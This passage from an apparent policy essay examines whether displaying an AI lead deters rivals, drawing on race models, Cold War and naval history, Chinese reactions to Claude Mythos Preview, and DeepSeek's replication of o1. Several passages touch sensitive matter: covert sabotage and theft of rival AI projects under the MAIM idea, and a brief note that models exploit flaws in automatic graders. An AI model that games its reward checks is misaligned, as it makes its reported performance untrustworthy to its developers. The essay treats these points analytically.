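The next table compares a close pair, with a capability gap of 0.09, and a distant pair, with a gap of 0.9. Enmity is 0.9 throughout. The rows for unlimited decisiveness follow from Emery-Xu and colleagues' formulas. The other rows, which they do not print, come from solving their equations numerically.

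| Pair | Decisiveness (m) | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 52% | 0% |
| Close | 5 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 54% | 55% |
| Close | Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.01 | 100% | 90% |
| Distant | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 71% | 0% |
| Distant | 5 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 79% | 15% |
| Distant | Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.10 | 100% | 0% |

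A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, because its rival is unlikely to catch up. When two rivals know they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. They cut it much less when luck plays a larger part in the race, because extra speed then adds less to their chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues averaged over all possible pairs to find the most dangerous information condition. In their main illustration, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. Secrecy does less well in a noisy race because a weak state that cannot see its rival still fears that it is behind and keeps cutting corners. If it could see that its rival was far ahead, it might compete less. At every value of m, having no information is at least as safe as having private information.

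It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. Companies now produce one AI model after another by broadly similar methods, which suggests high decisiveness. If so, disclosure is dangerous while the United States and China are only months apart. States act on what they believe about decisiveness, so a leader that advertises fast and certain progress could make a close race more dangerous even if the claim is exaggerated.

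The model can't show whether disclosure would persuade a rival to quit the race, because each state has a fixed budget and must compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the option of staying out to future work. A state can quit under Stafford and Trager's Hopeless Laggard effect, but in this model a state that learns it is far behind can at most compete less hard.

### Publishing to make a rival quit

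*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models two companies doing research in two stages. The leader has finished the first stage with a result between 0 and 1, where a higher number suggests a better product. It chooses whether to publish that result and whether to pay for the second stage. The follower has not finished the first stage yet and chooses whether to drop out.

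Publishing shows the follower that the leader means to continue, since a company about to abandon its project would gain nothing by publishing. This may persuade the follower to quit. But the follower can also learn from the published result and close part of the gap with the leader.

Suppose that the second stage costs 0.6, and that each product loses a fifth of its value if both companies finish. Under Gill's formulas, the follower should continue with a result of at least 0.2 if the leader has quit, but it needs at least 0.5 if the leader is continuing. A follower with a result of 0.4 would therefore quit if it learned only that the leader was continuing.

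Now suppose that publication lets the follower close half the gap to the leader's published result. If the leader publishes a result of 0.5, the follower's result rises from 0.4 to 0.45 and it still quits. If the leader publishes 0.8, the follower's result rises to 0.6 and it stays. This is why some leaders in Gill's model publish promising results but hide very good ones, and why leaders hide more when a rival can learn more from a publication.

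Gill found that when development is cheap and competition between the finished products is not too strong, nothing will make the follower quit, so the leader keeps its results secret. When development is expensive, publishing always deters the follower. When costs are moderate and competition is strong, the follower already assumes that the leader is continuing. The leader stays silent because publishing would not strengthen that belief and might help the follower catch up.

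American AI companies resemble that silent leader. They have spent so much on data centres that Chinese planners have little reason to doubt their commitment. A demonstration can do little more to convince them, but it can still teach Chinese engineers something. The published version of *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2008) similarly argues that when development costs are low, the leader can deter its rival just as well without disclosing anything.

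Gill's review of earlier work shows that the effect of a disclosure depends heavily on what else it reveals. In Jansen's model, a company with low research costs can make its rival invest less by revealing those costs, provided the rival learns little that is useful. Gordon assumed that a rival learns nothing technical, and found that disclosure can still backfire by spurring on a rival that has reached the same stage.

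Companies also publish results so that rivals cannot patent them later. Baker and Mezzetti studied this practice and calculated that one in six patents issued to IBM from 1996 to 2001 cited IBM's own earlier disclosures. A state gains nothing of this kind by publishing, because no patent office will rule on who leads in AI.

A very large prize gives the leader another reason to hide its progress. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, found that excessively strong rewards for winning can discourage companies from disclosing their breakthroughs. If American leaders believed that the first very powerful AI would decide the contest, they would have the most reason to hide the advance closest to it. Chinese planners can work this out too, so they should not assume that the best public model is the best one that exists.

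### Capabilities that lose value once shown

Armed forces make a similar choice about secret weapons. A weapon can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it, but revealing it may help the enemy find a way to counter it. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that in a long peacetime rivalry a state is more likely to reveal a capability that could be duplicated and that the adversary may be unable to counter.

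AI systems differ in how much value they lose when a state reveals them. Suppose an American model can break into Chinese computer networks through flaws that nobody else has found. Once the United States demonstrates this, China can search for the flaws and repair them, which makes the model much less useful. A model that designs chips doesn't have this problem, because the chips work just as well when a rival knows that a model designed them. Its owner has to worry about copying instead. In Allison, Herzog and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2020), Green and Long discuss the spread of technology with two of their readers.

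A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, gives the example of a long-range anti-ship missile. A navy could convince its rivals that it can hit ships from a certain distance without revealing the missile's technical details. AI companies do much the same when they sell access to a model but keep its trained parameters secret.

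### Why a rival may not believe it

A display without technical details is easier to fake. Software companies have often announced products long before they could sell them. Gill cites figures from Bayus and colleagues on 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 60% launched at least six months after they were announced, and 22% at least a year after. Competitors accused Microsoft of announcing software that it had not yet developed.

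Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state might reveal part of a weapons programme to mislead its competitors into wasting money on countermeasures to something they only partly understand. Chinese planners who know of this tactic could treat an American display as an attempt to steer their spending.

Honest displays can mislead too. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet and American warships in the Cold War. The Soviet navy put its missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while American ships carried their missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more impressive, although the American ones were better. AI demonstrations have the same weakness, because the tasks that look most impressive may be a poor guide to how a model performs in a factory or an army.

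*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, models two AI companies that each have a private system for detecting dangers in future AI. Each company decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A company that receives a warning may suspect its rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down. If companies select evidence to make a danger look worse, they undermine trust in all the evidence they share. Even when a warning is compelling, both may wait too long to act because they fear falling behind.

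The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the company receiving it can almost verify the evidence itself. The model concerns warnings of danger, but the same reasoning should apply to claims of superiority. This complicates dissuasion, because the rival that is easiest to discourage is far behind and may be unable to check whether the lead is real, while a close rival can check but will also see that it has a good chance of catching up.

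The leader could best resolve the doubt by letting people in the rival country use the model and test it on their own problems. But this may also help the rival more than other kinds of proof would, because it gives the rival outputs to study and perhaps to train its own models on.

Even a danger that everyone believes in may not slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI disaster. Such a disaster may convince both sides that a larger one would be worse than they had thought. But as long as the winner takes nearly everything, each still has a strong reason to deploy first. If each side believes its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the scare can speed up the race, because letting the rival finish first now looks more dangerous.

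### A lead as a reason to attack

A follower that believes in the lead could also try to destroy it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers commissioned by the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In it, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever it can really do. A government might attack first if it thought its rival was about to acquire an AI that could help disarm a nuclear power, even if no such AI were possible. Miles Brundage gives the same warning.

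James Fearon, in the same collection, argues that a government should be less afraid. An AI-assisted attack on a nuclear power's weapons would be extremely complex, and the attacker could not rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical computers off any network. If Fearon is right, China would remain safe from invasion even if the United States had a large lead in AI. But that only helps if Chinese leaders agree with him, and an American display meant to look overwhelming would make that harder.

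In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain both sides. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and call it mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) summarises the idea, no state would build superintelligent AI, because a rival would derail the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattack or a physical strike, and might escalate further. The rival would act because the AI might be dangerous in itself and because it might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

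Under MAIM, the follower deters the leader. Displaying a large lead is then risky because it may convince the rival that it is time to strike. Secrecy is also risky, because a rival that cannot see the project may overestimate its progress.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that this arrangement is better than a race, partly because both sides would slow down, but that deterrence probably could not stop AI progress for good. Algorithms and hardware would keep improving even if nobody dared to run the largest projects. Those improvements would allow dangerous projects to be smaller, making them easier to hide and harder to sabotage.

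A more immediate objection is that a state may be unable to recognise the project it has threatened to destroy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the RAND collection, note that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe are writing about arms control, but a state threatening sabotage would need much the same information. A data centre that trains a commercial model might also train the system that a rival fears, and the threat deters only if both sides know what would trigger an attack.

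The leader can also make sabotage harder by hiding or strengthening its facilities, two of the defences Mueller discusses. If only one side could do this, the threat would no longer be mutual. A follower that can break into the leader's computers may prefer to steal the AI instead. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players in all of its simulated AI races often stole model parameters or secret algorithms. The victims frequently found out only near the end, too late to recover. The paper describes such theft as one of the most likely triggers of a full-scale war late in an AI race. We can learn from games what players think of trying, but not how likely real governments are to do it. Still, the thefts point to a weakness in MAIM, because sabotaging a project does not remove a stolen copy.

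The objection about recognising the project seems the most serious, because it arises at the start of any crisis and a mistake could lead to an attack on an ordinary company's data centre. The MAIM proposal still usefully describes what a frightened follower might do, even if it would not produce a stable peace.

A leader that wants to show its lead without provoking an attack could threaten to retaliate. Mueller notes that this threat is weak against covert sabotage, since the victim may not know who was responsible or even that sabotage occurred. The leader could also reassure its rival by being more open about its projects or by sharing technology. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable, because uncertainty about rivals' capabilities is the main source of danger. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, since competitors cut corners to keep up. Openness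 about a project's progress would calm a rival that feared a surprise, but a close rival would also learn that it could still catch up.

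## What rivals did when they saw a lead

Governments have responded differently to seeing a rival pull ahead in an important technology. The Soviet Union sped up its bomb programme after Hiroshima, and the United States sped up its space programme after Sputnik. Germany slowed its battleship building a few years after Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, and the Soviet Union abandoned its plans to land on the Moon after Apollo 11. To judge how the visible lead affected each government, we need to know what that government was already planning.

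### The atomic bomb

The United States revealed its atomic bomb by destroying Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Five days later it released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had built the bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of Soviet spying on the project, gives several reasons for the release. Officials believed that citizens of a democracy should know about such an important weapon, and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway. They also hoped that a single approved account would limit leaks from journalists and former employees.

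Hiroshima raised the priority of a Soviet bomb project that already existed, so Mateusz is only partly right that the bombings caused the Soviet Union to develop its own nuclear weapons. Stalin had approved a small project during the war, and his spies were already reporting on the American one. One of them, the physicist Ted Hall, had offered his services in 1944, at the age of 19, so that the Soviet Union would not face blackmail at a peace conference. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, in charge of a special committee with wide powers over labour and materials.

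The Smyth Report left out important details, but the historian Michael Gordin, whom the study quotes, found that the Soviet programme still used it as a guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of new workers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had concentrated on protecting the most advanced technical secrets. His critics thought that even a general outline would save the Soviet Union time, and Gordin judges that the critics were closer to the truth. Stalin decided to copy the American route as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable.

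Spies filled some of the gaps by passing on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources gave Soviet scientists, who had reason to fear execution if their first test failed, confidence that the design was not an American trick. The design also helped them get around a shortage of high-grade uranium ore, which the Western allies had tried to buy up worldwide, because the poorer Soviet ore was adequate for making plutonium.

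The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably saved time, but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it. Hiroshima showed that a bomb was feasible and gave Stalin a reason to hurry, and his scientists learned from the stolen designs which route to take.

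The American nuclear monopoly did not make the Soviet effort look hopeless, partly because the monopoly was hard to use. In the *Superintelligence 7* discussion (KatjaGrace, 2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to bombing by overrunning the rest of Europe. Nobody can test either claim, but the United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union had time to catch up.

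### Sputnik

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, Americans already knew a satellite was possible. Both governments had announced plans for one in 1955, and an American army team led by the engineer Wernher von Braun had a rocket that could probably have launched one in 1956. The team put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

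A display should discourage a rival most when nobody doubts the goal is reachable, according to the calculation in the previous section. Sputnik met that condition and still spurred the United States on. One reason is that the Soviet lead was small and the United States was the richer country. The launch also made Americans think much more was at stake, since a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for science education.

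The United States responded to a later Soviet success by choosing a new goal. After Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth on 12 April 1961, President Kennedy asked his advisers for a dramatic space project that the United States could win. Von Braun recommended a Moon landing because it required a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had. Both countries would have to develop something new, so the Soviet head start would matter less. Kennedy announced the goal the next month. Displaying a lead in one contest may therefore push a rival to compete for a more distant goal, which it has a better chance of reaching first.

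### Germany and the Dreadnought

HMS *Dreadnought*, which joined the Royal Navy in December 1906, was faster than most battleships and carried ten heavy guns when most had four. Its construction took little more than a year, which showed foreign navies how quickly Britain could build. They learned little from the ship about what was possible, because designers in several countries were already considering the idea.

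Germany responded in 1908 by raising its rate of building to four large warships a year, and its first battleship of the new kind, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909. The new design also helped Germany by reducing the value of Britain's many older battleships, which left the German navy with a smaller lead to overcome.

Germany scaled back several years later. From 1912 it planned to start only two or three large warships a year. In early 1913 Admiral Tirpitz, who had led the naval build-up, said he could accept a British advantage of 16 battleships to 10.

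By then Britain had shown Germany more than a single ship. In 1909 it approved eight new dreadnoughts, and in March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would stay 60% ahead of Germany's existing programme and build two ships for each one Germany added to it. This was dissuasion as Kugler described it, because building more ships would leave Germany further behind.

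However, Germany had other reasons to slow down. Its government struggled to raise taxes for the fleet, and Russia was rebuilding its army after losing a war to Japan in 1905. Germany turned its attention to the land war it feared and in 1913 approved a very large expansion of its own army. British shipbuilding probably made the naval race look like a poor use of money, but without the Russian threat Germany might have continued anyway.

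Of these cases, the naval race best supports the idea that a leader can outbuild a follower. But this took years of spending and a promise to keep spending, and displaying the first ship only encouraged the rival to compete. The closest AI equivalent would be America's lead in data centres.

### The Soviet Moon programme

The Soviet government approved a Moon landing in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy announced the American one. The plan depended on a giant rocket called the N1, which failed on its first flight in February 1969. A second N1 exploded on 3 July, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon.

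The Soviet Union kept working on its Moon rocket, the N1, after Apollo 11 landed, which suggests that the landing alone did not persuade its leaders to give up. The N1 flew again in 1971 and 1972, failing both times, and the government halted the programme only in 1974. The engineers had been short of money and had never tested the complete first stage on the ground. Their chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had quarrelled with the country's leading maker of rocket engines and died in 1966. With a working rocket, the Soviet Union might still have landed cosmonauts on the Moon after the Americans, so technical failure explains the retreat at least as well as the American lead does.

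A smaller Soviet project offers clearer evidence of dissuasion. Engineers had designed the Zond spacecraft to carry cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. In December 1968, before any cosmonaut had flown in it, three Americans orbited the Moon in Apollo 8. An uncrewed Zond flew around the Moon and returned safely in August 1969, but the Soviet Union never sent a crew. Earlier Zond failures may have made officials cautious, but they gave up when they were close to success, and the most obvious change was that Americans had already reached the Moon.

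This resembles Stafford and Trager's Hopeless Laggard effect, because the second country to fly around the Moon gains very little. Soviet planners turned to space stations, where they could still come first, and launched the first one in 1971. AI differs because a company that comes second can still sell its model.

### How long followers took

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a table of strategic technology races, in which the second country usually arrived between a few months and a few years after the first. The dates of the races above, with two others added for comparison, fit that description:

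| Technology | First | Rival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | Just under 4 months |
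| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |

How quickly a rival matches a lead depends heavily on how far it had got before the lead was displayed. The Americans matched Sputnik in four months because they had nearly finished a satellite of their own, so we can learn little from that case about how long it takes to copy a surprise. The table also leaves out races in which the second country never matched the first, such as the race to land on the Moon, so a reader who saw only the table would think that followers always catch up.

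### AlphaGo and ChatGPT

AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Less than two months later, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

This sequence is why people call AlphaGo a Sputnik moment for China. But the Chinese government had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and officials would have needed more than two months to prepare a national strategy. The matches may have raised AI's priority or won the strategy more support, but the dates alone don't show that they caused it. Chinese engineers caught up quickly at Go, helped by a paper in which Google DeepMind explained its method. In March 2017, a program from Tencent won an international computer Go tournament.

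When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies already had large language models, including Baidu's Ernie. They learned from ChatGPT how popular a chatbot could be. Baidu presented its own chatbot in March 2023, and Alibaba followed in April. That same month, the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, called for attention to artificial general intelligence. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek were also founded in 2023. Chinese companies released similar products within months but took longer to match ChatGPT's quality.

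Rivals acknowledged the lead. Tsinghua AIIG and Alibaba's *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft policy paper on AI governance, says that the United States leads in the technology and its industrial use. Alibaba, one of the paper's two sponsors, kept building models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that in July 2026 the company previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which it called its most powerful model yet.

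The same article describes a steady run of other Chinese releases. DeepSeek released R1, a close copy of a result OpenAI had already shown, in January 2025 and a preview of V4 in April 2026. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but had fallen to ninth by September as American companies released newer models. Moonshot kept working on it and had an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by late November.

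### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 was closer to the kind of display needed to dissuade a rival. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that the model had found a 16-year-old security flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Anthropic described these abilities publicly but did not release the model to general users. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave a limited version to large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

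ChinaTalk found that few Chinese technology writers dismissed Anthropic's announcement as advertising, even though they could not use the model. It described their mood as "slightly-grudging esteem". One influential account, Cyber Zen Heart, observed that Anthropic was withholding its strongest model while telling everyone exactly how strong it was.

Dissuasion is supposed to make rivals despair of catching up, and an article in Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, came close to that. It called the belief that other companies, especially Chinese ones, would soon catch up an "illusory assumption". It argued that if American companies stopped offering their best models to the public, weaker competitors could no longer train on the outputs and would struggle even to find out how the models solved problems. The loss of access discouraged the writer more than the size of the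 lead did. The article did not report that any company had changed its plans.

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, argued in a speech on 24 June 2026 that China must have its own Mythos (Sina, *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文*, 2026). He announced an AI agent for finding software flaws and a system for automated defence. He also launched a security alliance that included the chip company Phytium and the operating-system company Kylin.

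Earlier that month, the US government had ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had temporarily shut them off. Zhou concluded that the United States had blocked its own most advanced models because they were a national strategic capability, which he compared to a nuclear weapon. He also complained that American organisations could use Mythos to search for flaws in Chinese software while Chinese companies had no access to the model.

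Zhou had security products to sell, which gave him a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. But his reasoning shows why hiding a model may not stop it from provoking a rival. A government that restricts a model tells the rival that it considers the model valuable, even if it reveals nothing about how the model works.

TechNews' *全球 AI 競爭格局重新洗牌？* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Zhipu's June model had caught up with Mythos in some security tasks, less than three months after Anthropic's announcement. The comparison covers only part of what Mythos can do, and Zhipu had probably started work on its model before April. As with Sputnik, the quick match may mainly show that the follower was already close.

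### Beijing's reaction

Chinese officials treated Mythos as a threat to China's security. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reported in August that they feared it would be used as an offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. Its unnamed sources said that Beijing was preparing possible responses, such as sanctions, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but was not planning immediate action against American developers.

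The most detailed public statement came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. His article appeared on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of China's internet regulator (Stan 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). Chen cites Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI is making it much easier to find software flaws and write malicious programs (Chinese text quoted in HK01, *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*). He says this puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He does not claim that anyone has used either model against China (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

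Chen lists six dangers, beginning with the use of AI to spread political rumours. Another is that countries with an advantage in AI will use export controls and closed models to hold others back. He also cites the military use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. He therefore treats the American lead as something China must protect itself from, and nothing in his list suggests that the contest is lost.

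Chen's policy section also calls for China to mobilise resources across the country, rely on its own technology and achieve a "systemic leap" in AI capabilities, as translated in Cowhig's *2026* (2026). Chen describes AI as the main arena of global technological competition. He also wants stronger safeguards, and China Daily put that part of the article in its headline, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

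Chen used Mythos as a new argument for a policy that China already had, and much of the language is older than Mythos. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025, a year before Anthropic's announcement, Xi Jinping called for nationwide mobilisation, self-reliance and a focus on applications. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reports that an official of the internet regulator said that November that AI would remain a priority in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030.

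Outside readers have interpreted the article similarly. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* reports that Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thinks Beijing sees foreign AI models as a direct threat and was setting out its limits before talks with the United States. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that Chen did not mention Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for slower development.

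In response to those calls, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Dario Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in *China Daily*, another state newspaper, called the proposal a response to Chinese competition and cited the success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Readers of the editorial would have concluded that the Americans were worried about losing their lead. Propaganda is a poor guide to what officials privately believe, but it shows that a government can present its rival's lead to the public as a sign of weakness.

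### Has anyone in China scaled back?

None of these articles and speeches describes a Chinese company or ministry that scaled back its work because the United States was ahead. The closest thing to official restraint is a proposal from Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The Business Times reports that it suggested tiered access to future models, based on their power and risks. Officials have also discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to reduce the dangers of Chinese models. Both the proposal and the discussions were about harm the models might do, and a country that expected to fall hopelessly behind would have less need for such rules.

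At least one Chinese company has stopped trying to build the largest models. In early 2025, 01.AI, the start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training them and began selling services built on DeepSeek's models. The cost of competing seems to have been the main reason, and 01.AI could stop because DeepSeek, another Chinese company, was giving its models away. This kind of withdrawal does little for the United States, because the engineers and customers stay in the Chinese industry.

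### What famous cases leave out

We cannot estimate from a handful of cases how often a visible lead discourages a rival. People remember Hiroshima and Sputnik partly because the responses were dramatic, so rivals may seem to speed up more often than they do. The cases also come from contests that governments already saw as races. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison may have "won" electricity without giving the United States any lasting advantage over other developed countries. If AI is more like electricity than the atomic bomb, a follower could do well without racing or giving up.

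Successful dissuasion is also hard to see. The Soviet Union denied for years that it had tried to land cosmonauts on the Moon, and some Western observers believed it. The truth came out only in 1989, two decades after Apollo 11. A Chinese company that cancelled a project after reading about Mythos would have little reason to announce it, and a minister would be unlikely to write in an official journal that China could not catch up. Cancelled chip orders or research staff moved to other work would be better evidence than public statements.

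Any such change might also take time. Germany cut its building rate more than five years after *Dreadnought* entered service, while the published Chinese reactions to Mythos cover only a few months.

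## How a follower copies an AI result

Chinese companies have released close equivalents of several American AI products within months, but the release dates alone do not show how their engineers did it. A follower can learn from the news that something works, published methods, a model's outputs, people who change jobs, and stolen code or parameters. These channels differ in how much they reveal and how easily a leader can restrict them.

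### News and published methods

Once a follower sees that a result is possible, it knows where to put its money. It must still find the method, though, and it does not know how many other methods the leader tried first. A leader can delay when followers see the result by keeping a new model inside the company.

A published method spares the follower most of the search for a method that works. Its engineers must still write the software, collect training data, find settings that keep the training stable and pay for enough chips. American companies now reveal less about their largest models than they once did, which gives followers less to copy. They still drop hints when they launch a product, as OpenAI did with o1, because they want to explain why it is impressive.

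### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model that December. Before answering a question, o1 works through it in a long passage of text called a chain of thought. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 9%.

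OpenAI also disclosed part of the method, including its use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Scores kept rising as OpenAI spent more computing power on this training and as it let the model think for longer. The company showed o1's chains of thought for several problems. But it did not reveal what it had rewarded, which problems it had trained on or how large the model was. Ordinary users saw only a summary of each chain, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full chains.

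These hints were consistent with several methods. Some outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's engineers tried both and gave them up. Grading steps was difficult because it was hard to define a single step of reasoning or judge whether it was correct, and because a model learns to exploit flaws in an automatic grader. Tree search had worked for AlphaGo, but it worked poorly here because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game.

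The method that worked was simpler. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a large language model it had already built. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked whether the final result was right. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to the formula

weight = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

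For example, if 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training used no human examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 rounds of training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check and revise its work.

This first version, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand tidier examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to write most of a new set of about 800,000 examples, trained on those, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

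DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, compared with 79.2% for the full o1. On the 2025 exam, which did not exist when DeepSeek trained R1, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. On a test of obscure facts, R1 answered only 30% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1. DeepSeek had therefore come close to o1 in mathematics but had not reproduced all of its abilities.

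DeepSeek put the cost of this work at $294,000, or 147,000 hours of chip time at $2 an hour. That excludes the failed experiments and the training of V3, for which DeepSeek had already given the better-known figure of about $5.6 million.

### Did DeepSeek copy o1?

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI named GPT-4o as the source but published no evidence, as Goldstein and Salib pointed out in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a more detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They claim that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to gather training data for its models, including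 R1 and V3. They also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data taken from American models.

The agencies' list of 12 models that DeepSeek distilled is not evidence that R1 was a copy of o1. It omits o1, and at least eight of the models on it came out after R1. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the period in which the agencies say the copying took place (late 2024 to mid-2025). DeepSeek may have used these later models for later versions of R1 and V3, but it could not have used them to build the original R1.

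GPT-4o is on the list and existed early enough for R1 to have learned from it. But R1 could hardly have learned to solve 80% of AIME problems by imitating a model that solved 9%. GPT-4o could have helped in other ways, such as by improving R1's writing.

DeepSeek's engineers concede that V3 may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, because many of the web pages in its training data contained answers those models had written. They say they trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding any text generated by AI for that purpose.

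DeepSeek also tried its method on a small Alibaba model from August 2024, which cannot have been trained on o1's output because it predates o1. The model then solved 22% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 8% for Alibaba's own finished version. The method therefore works without o1's text, but 22% is far below R1's 80%, and the experiment does not establish what data R1 was trained on.

The sequence of releases proves that hiding o1's chains of thought was not enough to keep its abilities out of Chinese hands for long, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek needed o1. DeepSeek had published its version of reinforcement learning in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1, and it previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI did. Most likely, o1 led DeepSeek to commit heavily to an approach it already had the tools to try. OpenAI had also announced a newer model, o3, a few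 weeks before R1 came out, and Goldstein and Salib describe o3 as far ahead of the competition.

### What distillation passes on

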